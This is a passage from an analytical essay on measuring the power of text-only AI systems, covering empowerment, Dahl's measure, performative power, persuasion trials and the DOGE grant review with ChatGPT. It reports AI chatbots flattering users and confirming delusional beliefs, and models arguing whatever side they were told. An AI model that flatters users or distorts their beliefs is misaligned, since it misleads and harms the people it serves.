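The other failure occurs when a person's controls produce the opposite of what she intends. Suppose she has two possible goals, and her controls deliver the one she wants 90% of the time and otherwise fail in a way that reveals nothing. An observer then learns 0.9 bits about her goal, a quantity called goal revelation. If someone swaps the controls so that aiming at one goal can only produce the other, an observer who knows about the swap still learns 0.9 bits, but she never gets what she wants. A text-only system is in the same position when it doesn't recognize that its reader is contrary. Although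 high attainment guarantees some influence, a system can have any amount of influence and still attain none of its goals.

The quantities also differ in less contrived cases. In random environments without useless switches or crossed wires, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues found an average of about 0.59 bits of empowerment, of which people's actions revealed about 0.50 bits about their goals. Success rates alone guaranteed about 0.27 bits. The state with the highest empowerment was also the state where actions revealed the most about goals in only 58% of cases.

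For the helmet adviser, with ζ set to 1 and no discount for delay, all four quantities are 0.029 bits. They are equal because the reader has only two possible responses, both of them goals, and tends to follow the advice. The quantities differ once the model includes outcomes that no goal depends on, or readers who react in ways the adviser doesn't expect.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also suggest a way to account for success that would have happened anyway. They compare how often people achieve the goals they pursue with how often the same results would satisfy a goal picked at random. The comparison gives 0 bits for the adviser whom everyone ignores, because both rates are 50%, and 0.029 bits again for the adviser with a 60% success rate. In the grant review, a system aiming at "cancelled" would nearly always have succeeded and one aiming at "kept" would have succeeded at most one time in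 ten, so the average success rate is at most 55%, or five points above chance. That seems about right. One still has to check whether the success rate is above or below chance, because an adviser with a 40% success rate also gets 0.029 bits.

An operator could estimate both rates from records of real use, as long as the records include each person's goal. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues recommend using the comparison to monitor a system but warn against training the system to improve its score.

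### What the modeler has to supply

The main objection to this view is that it makes the answers depend on a list of goals and a model of how people respond, both of which the modeler supplies.

The list of goals matters because Heitzig and Potham's formula counts every goal on it equally, so the treaty adviser and the system that orders an office's drinks still score 1 bit each. One could instead use the formula for its original purpose and calculate how the advice changes the power of the people it affects. This would account for the stakes, because a war would put many goals out of reach for millions of people and a wrong drink order would not. But it requires deciding how to compare one person's losses with another's gains. Heitzig and Potham deliberately give most weight to people with little power. If their inequality-aversion parameter is 1 and two people have 1 bit each, no gain to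 one can make up for the other's loss of her only bit.

A high score for human power would not guarantee honest advice either. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a system designed to raise it might mislead people about one another's likely behavior if the truth would make their goals harder to reach.

A small error in the model of readers can change the empowerment score a lot. If the helmet adviser moves people to 55% or 45% rather than 60% or 40%, empowerment falls by a factor of four, from 0.029 to 0.007 bits. Readers' responses also change over time. Penda's clinicians acted on the alerts much more after the first month, so a model of them from February would have been badly out of date by April.

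Theories of human error may help, but they are hard to quantify. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), an earlier version of Heitzig and Potham's work, assumes that people fall short of the best possible results because of limited information, faulty execution, other people's behavior and limits on their thinking. Researchers could also simulate readers. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) reports that large language models playing persuasion games come fairly close to correct Bayesian reasoning but depart from it in predictable ways, even when told to follow it. The larger models could also imitate several specific kinds of faulty reasoning on request. This is useful if researchers already know which kind real readers use, but the simulation can't identify it by itself.

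A modeler may also have reasons to prefer one answer. Heitzig and Potham worry that "convenient" but inaccurate models could lead to "wishful thinking", especially about human behavior. They are writing about an AI system that plans with such a model, but a company assessing its own product could make the same mistake. If the company assumes that clinicians check every suggestion carefully, its system will appear to have very little power.

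One contributor to *Bayesian persuasion*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong about applying the theory to persuasive AI, expects that defining the possible states of the world will be practically impossible in most cases.

The best reply is that leaving readers out still involves these choices, because it amounts to assuming that nobody responds or that everything on the screen matters equally. Both assumptions are usually false. When the model includes readers, people can debate and test what it assumes about them. Penda ran such a test when it hid the alerts from half of its clinicians, and other experiments have measured how much AI-written text changes people's minds.

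This reply is convincing for systems that help repeatedly with one kind of decision, where the outcomes are few and someone can observe what readers do. It is much weaker for a general chatbot, whose readers bring it every kind of question and rarely report what they did next. It also relies mostly on measured human responses, and it is unclear what calculating the reachable states adds to those measurements.

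## The view that power is measured by changes in what people do

If an estimate of a system's power depends mostly on measurements of its readers, one can leave out the reachable states and define power by those measurements alone. A system then has power over people to the extent that they would act differently if it wrote something different. The number of outputs it can choose from is no longer part of the definition, though it may still affect how much power the system has.

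### Dahl's difference in probabilities

The political scientist Robert Dahl proposed a measure of this kind in *The Concept of Power* (1957). He started from the idea that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B wouldn't otherwise do. Someone who stands on a street corner and silently commands the cars to keep to the right has no power over the drivers, who would keep right anyway. A police officer who sends the same cars down a side street does. Dahl measured the amount of power by subtracting one probability from another:

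power of A over B = P(B does x if A does w) − P(B does x if A doesn't do w)

For the obliging engineer and her bridge, the difference between a "yes" and a "no" is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The difference between a "yes" and no answer is only 0.3, so anyone who uses the measure has to specify the alternative. The faulty system that can only write "yes" also scores 0.3 when the alternative is silence. That score seems right as a measure of the difference made by installing the system, but wrong as a measure of what the system could have chosen.

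Dahl's difference easily handles several cases that caused trouble earlier. It is 0 for an unread reply. It is −1 for the contrary engineer, whereas empowerment was 1 bit whether she obeyed or did the opposite. In the shareholder example, POWER was 1/2 + d/6, where d is Dahl's difference. In the grant review, the difference between a "Yes" and a "No" was at most about 0.1.

But the measure covers only one A, one B and one act. A chatbot has a great many readers, and its operator can change what it writes to all of them at once.

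### Performative power

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define a similar quantity for a company whose algorithm serves a whole population:

P = the largest value, over all actions f in F, of (1/|U|) × Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

U is the population, and the sum runs over every person u in it. F is the set of actions open to the company, such as the versions of a model it could release. The data z(u) describe what person u does now, and z_f(u) describes what she would do if the company took action f. The function "dist" measures how far apart the two are, and E averages over chance. Performative power is the largest average change in people's behavior that the company could cause.

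If the helmet adviser currently recommends against helmets, reversing its advice would raise each reader's chance of wearing one from 40% to 60%. If distance is measured as the change in that chance, the adviser's performative power is 0.2. Unlike empowerment, performative power doesn't rise when the adviser sends a million separate messages instead of one. But because it is an average, it is also 0.2 for an adviser with a single reader. Multiplying it by the number of readers gives the number of people who would act differently.

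A prediction is "performative" if it changes what it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the idea to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would alter the economy it described. A forecast of light traffic can make itself false by attracting drivers to the road. When a video site predicts that a visitor will like a video and therefore displays it prominently, she becomes more likely to watch it.

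A forecast that influences its own outcome can still be perfectly accurate. In the 1950s Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon showed that if outcomes respond smoothly enough to a published forecast, at least one forecast will come true after publication. Suppose a chatbot predicts what share of a union's members will vote to strike, and the actual share is 0.3 plus 0.4 times the prediction. A prediction of 50% then produces a vote of 50%, while a prediction of 20% would have produced 38%. Someone who checked only the 50% forecast would find it accurate and see no sign that it had influenced the vote.

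Hardt and colleagues distinguish two ways a company can make its predictions more accurate. It can learn what people already do, or steer them towards behavior that is easier to predict. They prove that the most a company can gain by steering is proportional to its performative power, so a company with very little of it can do almost as well by only studying its users. The same distinction applies to other aims. OpenAI could make ChatGPT more popular by learning which answers people find useful, or by making people more fond of flattery.

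### A lower bound from one change

Nobody can try every version of a model on everyone, but the effect of a single action gives a lower bound on performative power, which is the largest effect of any available action. If a company changes its system in one way and observes a 5-point effect, its performative power is at least 5 points, apart from sampling error.

A standard experiment can also underestimate the effect of the action it tests. If a new version makes half of its users 10 percentage points more likely to wear helmets and the other half 10 points less likely, the average effect is 0. Performative power measures the size of each person's change, whatever its direction, so it should be 10 points here.

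Hardt and colleagues calculate one lower bound from an earlier study of search advertising. Moving an advertisement from the second position to the first increased clicks by 4.8 per 1,000 appearances, from a base of about 23, an increase of 21%. The calculation assumes that the advertisements shown to one person don't affect what another person clicks.

An outsider can also run the experiment. In *An Engine Not a Camera* (2024), Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt gave volunteers a browser extension that randomly rearranged their search results, and compared what they clicked. Results moved down from the top lost a substantial share of their clicks. The extension didn't need the search company's cooperation, and in principle a similar one could alter some of a chatbot's replies. It would be harder to observe what people did after reading those replies than to count clicks.

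### Competition and outside options

People are harder to steer if they can leave. Hardt and colleagues show this in a model in which a company accepts or rejects people based on their records, which people can change with some effort. Suppose a lender's loan is worth $500 to an applicant. She will put up to $500 worth of effort into meeting the lender's standard. If she can get a loan worth $400 elsewhere, she will put in at most $100 worth. The lender's performative power is therefore limited by how much better its loan is than her next-best option, and it falls to 0 if the two are equally good.

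Competition between two lenders may be enough to eliminate performative power. If one raises its standard, applicants go to the other without changing their records. Under the model's conditions, both lenders end up with the lowest standard they can afford, and neither has any performative power unless they collude.

These applicants know what the lender wants from them and what they give up by complying, but a chatbot's reader may not notice her opinion shifting during a conversation, or may be glad of it. She then has no reason to switch to a rival. Competition probably does more to limit prices and tiresome rules than to limit influence that people enjoy. GPT-4o's flattery appealed to the users who tried it before launch, and a competing model that flattered less might have lost those users.

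### Effects on political attitudes

Several trials have measured how much conversations with AI change people's minds. The largest, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), included 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked by text with one of 19 language models, and rated the statement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers told the model which side to argue and compared the results with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

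Two versions of GPT-4o moved people by 8.6 and 11.8 points. Both could write the same texts, and the researchers attribute the gap to how OpenAI had trained them after the initial stage. Instructing a model to present facts and evidence raised the average effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points. Tailoring the argument to the individual added only about 0.4 points, so being able to send each reader a different text mattered little here.

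Interaction mattered more, as a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written. A month after the first experiment, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

These effects seem large next to ordinary campaigning. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, ran two experiments on 19,145 people with questions from American politics. In one, chatbots raised the share who supported cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants by 20 percentage points, while a video of a human advocate raised it by 13.5. The chatbots had an advantage, since a typical conversation had seven turns and the video lasted at most a minute. Chen and colleagues also found that telling models to use facts made some more persuasive but made GPT-4.1 considerably less so, which suggests that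 the earlier result about facts doesn't hold for every model.

### From attitudes to petitions and donations

Because people can change their minds without acting on it, *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could get people to act. In two experiments with 14,779 UK adults, the models tried to persuade participants to sign a real petition on a subject such as nuclear disarmament or the treatment of pigs. To sign, participants had to enter their name and email address on a website and agree to receive messages from the organization behind the petition. The control group discussed a non-political topic, such as recycling, with an AI model.

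The persuasive conversations raised the chance of signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. Participants in the first experiment also gave the organization about 8 pence more from a bonus of 50 pence to £4. They clicked a screen slightly more often to earn money for it, but this effect was no longer statistically significant when the analysis excluded the petition on child poverty.

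The researchers then tested whether the models and instructions that changed attitudes most also produced the most signatures, and found no evidence that they did. The correlation was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instruction in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second. With so few points, these figures are weak evidence that there is no relationship. A rough calculation for the first experiment gives a 95% confidence interval from about −0.5 to 0.5.

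Other results make it more plausible that changes in attitudes differ from changes in actions. Giving facts about the issue was among the best of the eight strategies at changing attitudes and the worst at producing signatures, although it still raised signing by 16 points. Attitudes changed mostly among people who hadn't supported the petition beforehand, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported it and only needed someone to ask them.

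(The correlations compare strategies, not people. They don't show that a person who changed her mind was no more likely to sign.)

### Experts, speed and the length of a reply

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared language models with people who are unusually good at persuasion. Across four experiments, 6,923 participants had 18,978 text conversations without being told whether the other party was a person or an AI. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who voted on which political issues to use and earned bonuses for doing well. In the experiments on attitudes, the average effects compared with an unpolitical conversation were:

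| Persuader | Effect on agreement, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after about eight hours of coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | about 13 |

In the test most relevant to small action spaces, the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed. Normally it wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. With the restriction, its effect fell from about 14 points to just under 10, the same as the coached debaters' effect.

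So the channel's width matters, but less than proportionally. Shortening each reply by about four-fifths, together with the delay, removed about 30% of the influence. The number of factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and across all conditions the number of claims predicted persuasion very well. Whether the claims were true made little difference, and participants were poor at spotting false ones. These results don't show what would happen if the AI could write only "yes" or "no". A one-word answer contains no argument, so its influence depends on the reader already being prepared to act on it.

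In a final experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Conversations with an AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years, but they had to type and might do better face to face.

In September 2026 the researchers contacted participants again. Among 2,782 people from the attitude experiments, the effect of talking to the AI had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 after 5 to 10 months (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on donations when participants received a new bonus about four and a half months after the conversation. The researchers had preregistered the main experiments but not this follow-up.

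About 14% of the AI's effect on attitudes therefore remained. If the effect had kept shrinking by 60% every month, as the earlier trial's first month might suggest, almost none would have been left after ten months. The decline seems to slow over time, although the two trials used different models and issues. Someone who talks to a chatbot every week might be persuaded again before the last effect wears off, but none of these trials tested that.

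### Paid participants and ordinary users

All of these people had agreed to take part in a study and were paid for their time. That makes the comparisons between groups reliable, but it doesn't show how often people outside a study would spend ten minutes being persuaded. If one user in 100 would have a conversation like those in the petition experiments, an effect of 19.7 percentage points on those users would be about 0.2 points across all users, or roughly 2,000 extra signatures per million users.

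For this reason the trials give a lower bound on the performative power of an operator that can also pay people to listen, but not on an operator's performative power over its ordinary users. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that for political action, the main obstacle may be getting people to engage at all rather than finding the right words.

The trials also differ from everyday use in ways that could make them underestimate influence. A person who asks a chatbot for help with a decision has chosen to consult it, may trust it more than a stranger in a survey, and may return many times. However, most ordinary chatbots have no instruction to win her over to a particular side, and friends, newspapers and rival campaigns will give her other views. The acts in the trials, such as signing a petition, also demanded much less of people than changing their vote or refusing a vaccine would.

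*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of recruitment by analyzing 1.5 million real conversations that people had with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, between December 12 and 19, 2025. Another copy of Claude read the conversations and rated their potential to "disempower" the user. The researchers used this word to mean leaving the user with false beliefs, replacing her moral judgments, or taking over decisions that should reflect her own values.

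Severe potential of each kind appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. The most common was severe potential to distort beliefs, at 0.076%, or about one in 1,300. In these conversations, the chatbot had often enthusiastically confirmed a user's belief that people were persecuting her, or that she had a divine mission. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software. The researchers calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs.

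These ratings don't measure power in Dahl's sense, because they don't compare what users believed with what they would have believed otherwise. Someone who thinks her neighbors are spying on her may keep thinking so whatever the chatbot writes. The researchers did look for signs of actual harm, such as a user expressing regret or acting on a false belief. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. They think these figures are probably lower bounds, because people who come to regret something often don't return to mention it.

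I would be less sure

about the lower bound, a skeptic might reply, because errors by the model that rated the conversations could also inflate such small numbers. If it wrongly flagged only one ordinary conversation in 2,000, that alone would produce a rate of 0.05%. In the researchers' tests, over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale had only four levels.

The trials therefore have a good comparison, but people used the models under artificial conditions. The conversation study covers ordinary use without anything to compare it against. An operator could get a good comparison under ordinary conditions by randomly giving its users different versions of a model and then finding out what they did. Penda did roughly this with its clinicians.

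### One model and many users

Even a tiny effect can matter if it pushes many people in the same direction. Suppose a million users consult chatbots before deciding whether to vote for a proposal, and each conversation makes the user one percentage point more likely to vote for it.

If the direction of each change is independent of the others, like a coin toss, most of the changes cancel out. The typical net effect (one standard deviation) is 0.01 × √1,000,000 = 10 votes. If every change is in the same direction, the net effect is 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000 votes.

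| Direction of the one-point changes | Net effect on a million users |
|---|---|
| Independent for each user | about 10 votes either way |
| 55% towards the proposal, 45% against | 1,000 votes |
| All towards the proposal | 10,000 votes |

A small imbalance is enough to matter. If a million people each vote independently with a probability of about one half, chance alone moves the total by about 500 votes. Nobody would notice a net effect of 10 votes, but an effect of 10,000 is 20 times as large as that variation.

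A million human advisers with different opinions would resemble the first row of the table, while a million conversations with one model could resemble the last, because the same training and standing operator instructions shape every reply. Persuasion trials suggest that an operator could choose which way those replies push people. In the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, the models complied with instructions to argue the assigned side in every conversation.

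A shared model doesn't necessarily influence everyone in the same direction, however. A model that flatters its users will tend to agree with both supporters and opponents of the proposal. This same behavior pushes the two groups apart, so its effects on the vote largely cancel, though it may still do damage by making each side more certain. In the conversation study, Sharma and colleagues found that flattering agreement was the most common way the chatbot risked distorting people's beliefs.

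If distance means the change in each person's probability, performative power is the same in all three rows, an average of one percentage point. To capture the effect on the vote, the modeler has to measure the change in the total instead, or treat the electorate as a single unit. But a measure based only on the total would miss the influence of a model that pushed the two halves of a country in opposite directions, because the changes would cancel out.

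Most of ChatGPT's nearly 1 billion weekly users never ask it about a given proposal, many aren't entitled to vote on it, and some ask only after they have decided. It would therefore be wrong to multiply the total by one percentage point and conclude that the operator controls 10 million decisions. If one user in 1,000 consulted the chatbot about the proposal while still undecided, that would be a million people, and the table would apply.

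Competition reduces the number of people any one company can influence. If ten companies shared the users equally, a change by one of them would reach only a tenth of users. But competition limits influence less if the models resemble one another. Ten models that lean the same way have the same combined effect as one model with all the users, even if the companies never coordinated.

### Whose power it is

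One objection is that performative power belongs to the operator, not the model. The definition refers to actions a company can take. In the persuasion trials, the researchers chose what the models would argue for, so the trials measured what someone who controls a model can achieve with it.

The objection is correct about the definition, and whose power it is remains a separate dispute. But the same calculation works for any set of alternatives. A researcher can replace the versions the company might deliberately release with the ways the model might behave after a training mistake or after an intruder alters its instructions. The calculation then gives the largest change in people's behavior that a difference in the model's behavior could cause, whether or not anybody chose that difference. For example, OpenAI didn't intend to release a model that flattered people as much as GPT-4o did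 in April 2025, but the effects on users didn't depend on its intentions.

A high score means that a change in a model's replies would matter a great deal. It takes other evidence to judge how likely such a change is, whether the model itself might cause it, and whether the model would ever use its influence to get something.

### What counts as a large change

The result also depends on how the researcher measures distance. In the petition experiments, giving people facts about the issue was one of the most powerful strategies when measured by the change in attitudes but the least powerful when measured by the change in signatures, and both rankings are valid. The time of measurement matters too. In the trial with expert persuaders, the effect on attitudes was about seven times as large on the day as it was months later.

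Hardt and colleagues accept this and leave open how best to choose. They give the example of a video site whose rules change what creators produce. Distance should reflect the burden of changing the videos if we care about the creators, or the effect of the new videos on viewers if we care about them.

This is a milder version of the problem with POWER, where the score depended on how much the modeler assumed peace and war mattered compared with lunch. Performative power still requires a judgment about what matters, but once someone has made it, the remaining question is about observable behavior. Two people who disagree about whether signatures or opinions matter more can still agree that the strategy of giving facts produced fewer signatures.

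Another objection is that the measure counts harmless and beneficial changes as well as harmful ones. A chatbot that persuaded everyone to write "separate" instead of "seperate" would cause a very widespread but harmless change in behavior. AI Consult changed what clinicians did, apparently for the better.

Hardt and colleagues agree that power and harm are different and that inferring one from the other takes further argument. They recommend using performative power to flag situations that deserve a closer look, which seems sensible. The ability to improve many people's decisions usually comes with some ability to make them worse, so a beneficial record isn't a reason to ignore a high score. But the two abilities needn't be equal. Clinicians who gladly accept a reminder to check a child's heart might well reject advice to withhold oxygen, and an experiment that tests only good advice can't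 show whether they would.

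## The view that the power belongs to those who use the answers

Some people hold that the power belongs to the people and institutions that use a text-only system's answers, because they can reject them. A clinician who would reject advice to withhold oxygen, for example, could reject any other advice too. On this view, the system is an instrument, and its words have no effect until someone acts on them. If it changes what many people do, that shows how much they use it rather than how much power it has.

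### The case for calling the system an instrument

The grant reviews illustrate this view. ChatGPT answered "No" for roughly 400 grants, and the officials cancelled about nine in ten of those anyway. Justin Fox used its explanations as grounds for cancelling grants, while Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chairman, used them to argue for keeping some. Lawyers later showed McDonald the explanation for a project to digitize African-American newspapers, which described the project as sharing "underrepresented voices". He still didn't think the project had anything to do with DEI. Both men had the same explanations, and the result depended on what each man wanted and which of them could cancel a grant, neither of which ChatGPT controlled.

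A common definition of power, the ability to achieve one's goals, supports this view. By that definition, a system without goals can't have power, however large the effects of its output. A pharmacist's scale, for example, has no goals. If it reads too low, patients get too much medicine, but hardly anyone would say the scale has power over them.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joe Carlsmith makes a similar requirement part of an argument about catastrophe. He worries about highly capable systems that make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. These systems also have what he calls strategic awareness, meaning their plans draw on a reasonably accurate picture of what power over people would let them do. A system that labels one grant description at a time needs neither plans nor such a picture. But Carlsmith is describing one route to disaster, so his argument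 doesn't show that systems without these features are harmless.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor instead distinguish what an AI system is capable of from the power that people give it. A more capable model doesn't automatically control more money, machines or decisions, because someone has to give it that control. A company could also give a mediocre model a great deal of power. Penda's trial fits this account well, because the same model commented on the notes of both groups of clinicians, and Penda decided whose screens would show the comments.

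The pharmacist's scale also shows why the view is unsatisfying. Someone responsible for the patients could agree that the scale is only an instrument and still need to know that it reads low, how many prescriptions depend on it and whether the pharmacist ever checks it.

### What the court decided

The same dispute came up in the lawsuit over the grants. According to the Associated Press report carried by WTOP, the government mainly argued that the cuts were lawful ways to carry out the president's directives and reduce spending. Its lawyers also suggested that if anything had classified the grants by viewpoint, it was ChatGPT, and that Fox had used the tool only to bring out context from the grant descriptions.

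McMahon compared this to a television comedian's excuse, "The devil made me do it". She wrote that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument" and that the two were not distinct for constitutional purposes. DOGE had picked the tool, written the question, chosen the criterion (whether a grant related "at all" to DEI) and adopted the answers wholesale. Fox called them an "intermediary step", but neither he nor the government could name a grant he had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT's reasons for a "Yes". She added that lawyers who file briefs with invented citations could also blame ChatGPT, but that most accept their punishment instead.

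Fox had also endorsed some of the answers under oath. One "Yes" was for a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black Americans during Reconstruction. When a lawyer asked why that was DEI, Fox replied, "It's focused on a singular race."

The government was responsible even for patterns that Fox hadn't asked for. He never told ChatGPT whether to sort grants by race, sex or religion, and McMahon found hundreds of explanations that rested on such characteristics alone. ChatGPT answered "Yes" for a series of discussions about Chinese American veterans and "No" for a project in which veterans and other people in West Texas would read books about war. McMahon treated these answers as the government's own classifications. Fox's ignorance of how ChatGPT understood "DEI" didn't help the government's case.

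The ruling settles who is legally responsible but not how much ChatGPT's answers affected the outcome, which McMahon didn't need to decide. Part of its reasoning also supports opponents of the instrument view. McMahon blamed the officials partly because they copied the answers without checking them, but the less a reader checks, the more the result depends on what the system writes.

McMahon looked past formal roles to decide who held power. The government had described DOGE as purely advisory, and McDonald testified that he "was the final decider". She believed neither claim and considered McDonald's name on the letters "a fig leaf", because he couldn't explain why DOGE had kept some grants and cancelled others, and he had written to Fox that "it's your decision".

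By the same reasoning, an AI system that officially only advises might hold the real power. But DOGE did much more than give advice that people followed. It drew up the lists, overruled McDonald and sent the letters itself. ChatGPT did none of these things, and there is little sign that the power DOGE had taken from McDonald at NEH then moved to ChatGPT.

### When nobody uses the right to refuse

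People could also lose power without any AI system seeking it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people's interests partly because they depend on people to work, buy things, pay taxes and fight wars. If AI can do more of this, institutions will have less reason to respond to what people want. Each decision to replace people with AI may look sensible to whoever makes it. The losses can reinforce one another, for example if companies that no longer need many workers use their wealth to influence the law.

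The argument covers all kinds of AI, including systems that act directly. It is a forecast about whole societies, so a few cases can't confirm it. But giving advice is one way the process might begin. An official who starts by consulting a system could end up signing whatever it writes, even though the system has no goals and she keeps all her formal authority.

A defender of the instrument view can reply that she is still free to refuse. That is true, but the freedom does little for anyone if she never uses it, and she might have several reasons not to. One is time. According to the American Council of Learned Societies' *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), DOGE terminated nearly all of NEH's grants within 22 days. Suppose Fox and Nate Cavanaugh had wanted to check ChatGPT's answers by reading the applications, at half an hour each. The 1,162 applications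 would have taken 581 hours, while two people who work eight hours a day for 22 days have only 352. (In this case the hurry was deliberate. Cavanaugh testified that DOGE acted quickly to keep government employees from "dragging their feet".)

People also can't refuse an answer they don't know about. McDonald read ChatGPT's explanations without knowing where they came from, and testified that he didn't consider AI an appropriate tool for choosing which grants to end. When the grant holders sued, the government first produced 27 documents as the complete record of its decision, and none of them mentioned AI. ChatGPT's role came out only when the government produced about 3,700 more documents, after McMahon ordered it to complete the record.

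The lawsuit is also evidence for the other side, since a court blocked the terminations and later overturned them. People who have handed over a decision can sometimes take it back. But the final ruling came 13 months after the letters went out, and it required organizations with the money and patience to sue.

A reader who rarely rejects an answer hasn't necessarily given up control. By law, NEH's chairperson must normally wait for a recommendation from a council of private citizens before deciding on an application, but doesn't have to follow it. Adam Wolfson, who has served as acting chairman, testified that chairs follow these recommendations more than 90% of the time because they trust the peer review behind them. It would be odd to conclude that the council runs the agency, since experts have already read the applications and a chair who doubts a recommendation can find out what they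 thought.

How well readers check a system depends on which answers they reject. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong, and an official overrides 50. If she picks the 50 at random, she will on average correct 5 mistakes and introduce 45 new ones, leaving 140. If all 50 are mistakes, she leaves only 50. Her override rate is 5% in both cases, so it doesn't show how well she catches mistakes. A better test would mix deliberately bad recommendations in with the real ones and count how many she catches.

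### Would another model have changed the outcome?

Some of this dispute is only about the word "power", but the two views also lead to different predictions. If people merely use a system's answers for their own purposes, it shouldn't matter much which system they consult. They should also be willing to go against its answers, and the answers shouldn't favor any end except the user's own. Researchers can check each of these predictions, at least in principle.

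The court exhibits contain the descriptions and the question used in the grant reviews, so someone could put them to several other models. McMahon mentions no such comparison in the opinion. Some of ChatGPT's answers look like ones another model might not have given. It answered "Yes" for the repair of a Dutch colonial house in Albany, for an edition of the laws of ancient Rome and for recordings of the Boston Pops orchestra.

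Different answers might not have changed the outcomes, though. A model that answered "No" to everything would have given a "No" to about 760 grants that received a "Yes". At most one in ten grants with a "No" survived, so this would have saved about 76 grants at most, and probably fewer, because the officials seem to have chosen the survivors for their subjects. American Council of Learned Societies reports that 97% of the grants active on April 1 were gone by April 3. With so few survivors, no set of answers could have made much difference unless the officials had been willing to act on it.

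If the officials had stopped after cancelling the grants linked to DEI, the same replacement would have saved all 760. Because Fox and Cavanaugh also targeted the remaining Biden-era grants, ChatGPT's influence on the final outcome was at most about a tenth of what it might have been. This supports the instrument view, but it also means that slightly less determined officials would have unintentionally given ChatGPT a great deal of influence.

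These estimates are consistent with the ruling, even though McMahon writes that DOGE terminated 1,057 grants because it related them to DEI "and that basis alone". The officials had two grounds for cancelling a grant, its link to DEI and its award under President Biden, and either was enough. They could therefore have cancelled a particular grant because of DEI even if they would have cancelled it anyway. The lawsuit was about their reasons, whereas the question here is what would have happened otherwise.

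GPT-4o is harder to assess. OpenAI removed several models from ChatGPT on the same day in August 2025, which created a rough natural experiment. If GPT-4o's replies caused the protest, its regular users should have complained far more often than regular users of the other models. If people mainly disliked losing a familiar tool without notice, the rates should be similar. We can't compare the rates because the numbers of regular users and complaints for each model are missing.

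There is some evidence from April, when OpenAI released the more flattering GPT-4o partly because users who tested it had liked it. A blunter version might not have passed that test. The choice of model probably mattered, but it mattered because OpenAI had decided to give users' approval so much weight.

### How often do readers override the answer?

The court record doesn't include a count of overrides, but the earlier estimates allow a rough one. The last column shows what would have happened if the officials had cancelled every grant without reading any of the answers:

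| ChatGPT's answer | Number of grants | Officials went against it | If they had cancelled everything unread |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | about 760 | no known case | 0 |
| "No" | about 400 | about 360 or more | 400 |
| Total | 1,162 | about 31% or more | about 34% |

Judging by the separate rows, the officials accepted every "Yes" from ChatGPT and rejected nearly every "No". That is almost exactly what they would have done if they had never opened it, so the 31% override rate probably doesn't mean that they weighed each answer. They agreed with ChatGPT more than two-thirds of the time, but most of that agreement can't be evidence of influence.

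The figure of zero for "Yes" is also less certain than it looks. Neither Fox nor the government gave an example of a "Yes" that he rejected, but that isn't the same as checking every "Yes". Someone could compare the roughly 40 grants on DOGE's "To Keep" list with ChatGPT's answers. McDonald couldn't explain, for example, why DOGE kept a grant for 200 encyclopedia entries on Virginia in the Revolutionary era while cancelling others that concerned inclusiveness. If ChatGPT answered "Yes" for any grant on that list, the officials overruled it in both directions.

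Penda's trial provides a much better measurement, because its hidden alerts show what clinicians would have done anyway. By the end, in the group that could see the alerts, about 35% of visits began with a red alert and 20% ended with one. If every visit that ended with a red alert had also begun with one, clinicians resolved the alert in about 43% of the visits that began with one. In the group that couldn't see the alerts, 45% to 50% of visits began with a red alert and 40% ended with one, so by the same calculation clinicians resolved between 11% and 20%.

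The visible alerts therefore seem to have changed what happened in roughly 23% to 32% of these visits, not in 43%. This estimate is crude because some visits will have turned red only later, and the clinicians with the tool had learned to avoid the simpler mistakes, so the alerts they still received may have been harder to resolve. An unresolved alert also isn't always a refusal, since the clinician may have agreed with it but been unable to get the test done. Even so, the system influenced these clinicians, although they left more than half of its most serious warnings unresolved and were plainly not rubber-stamping its advice.

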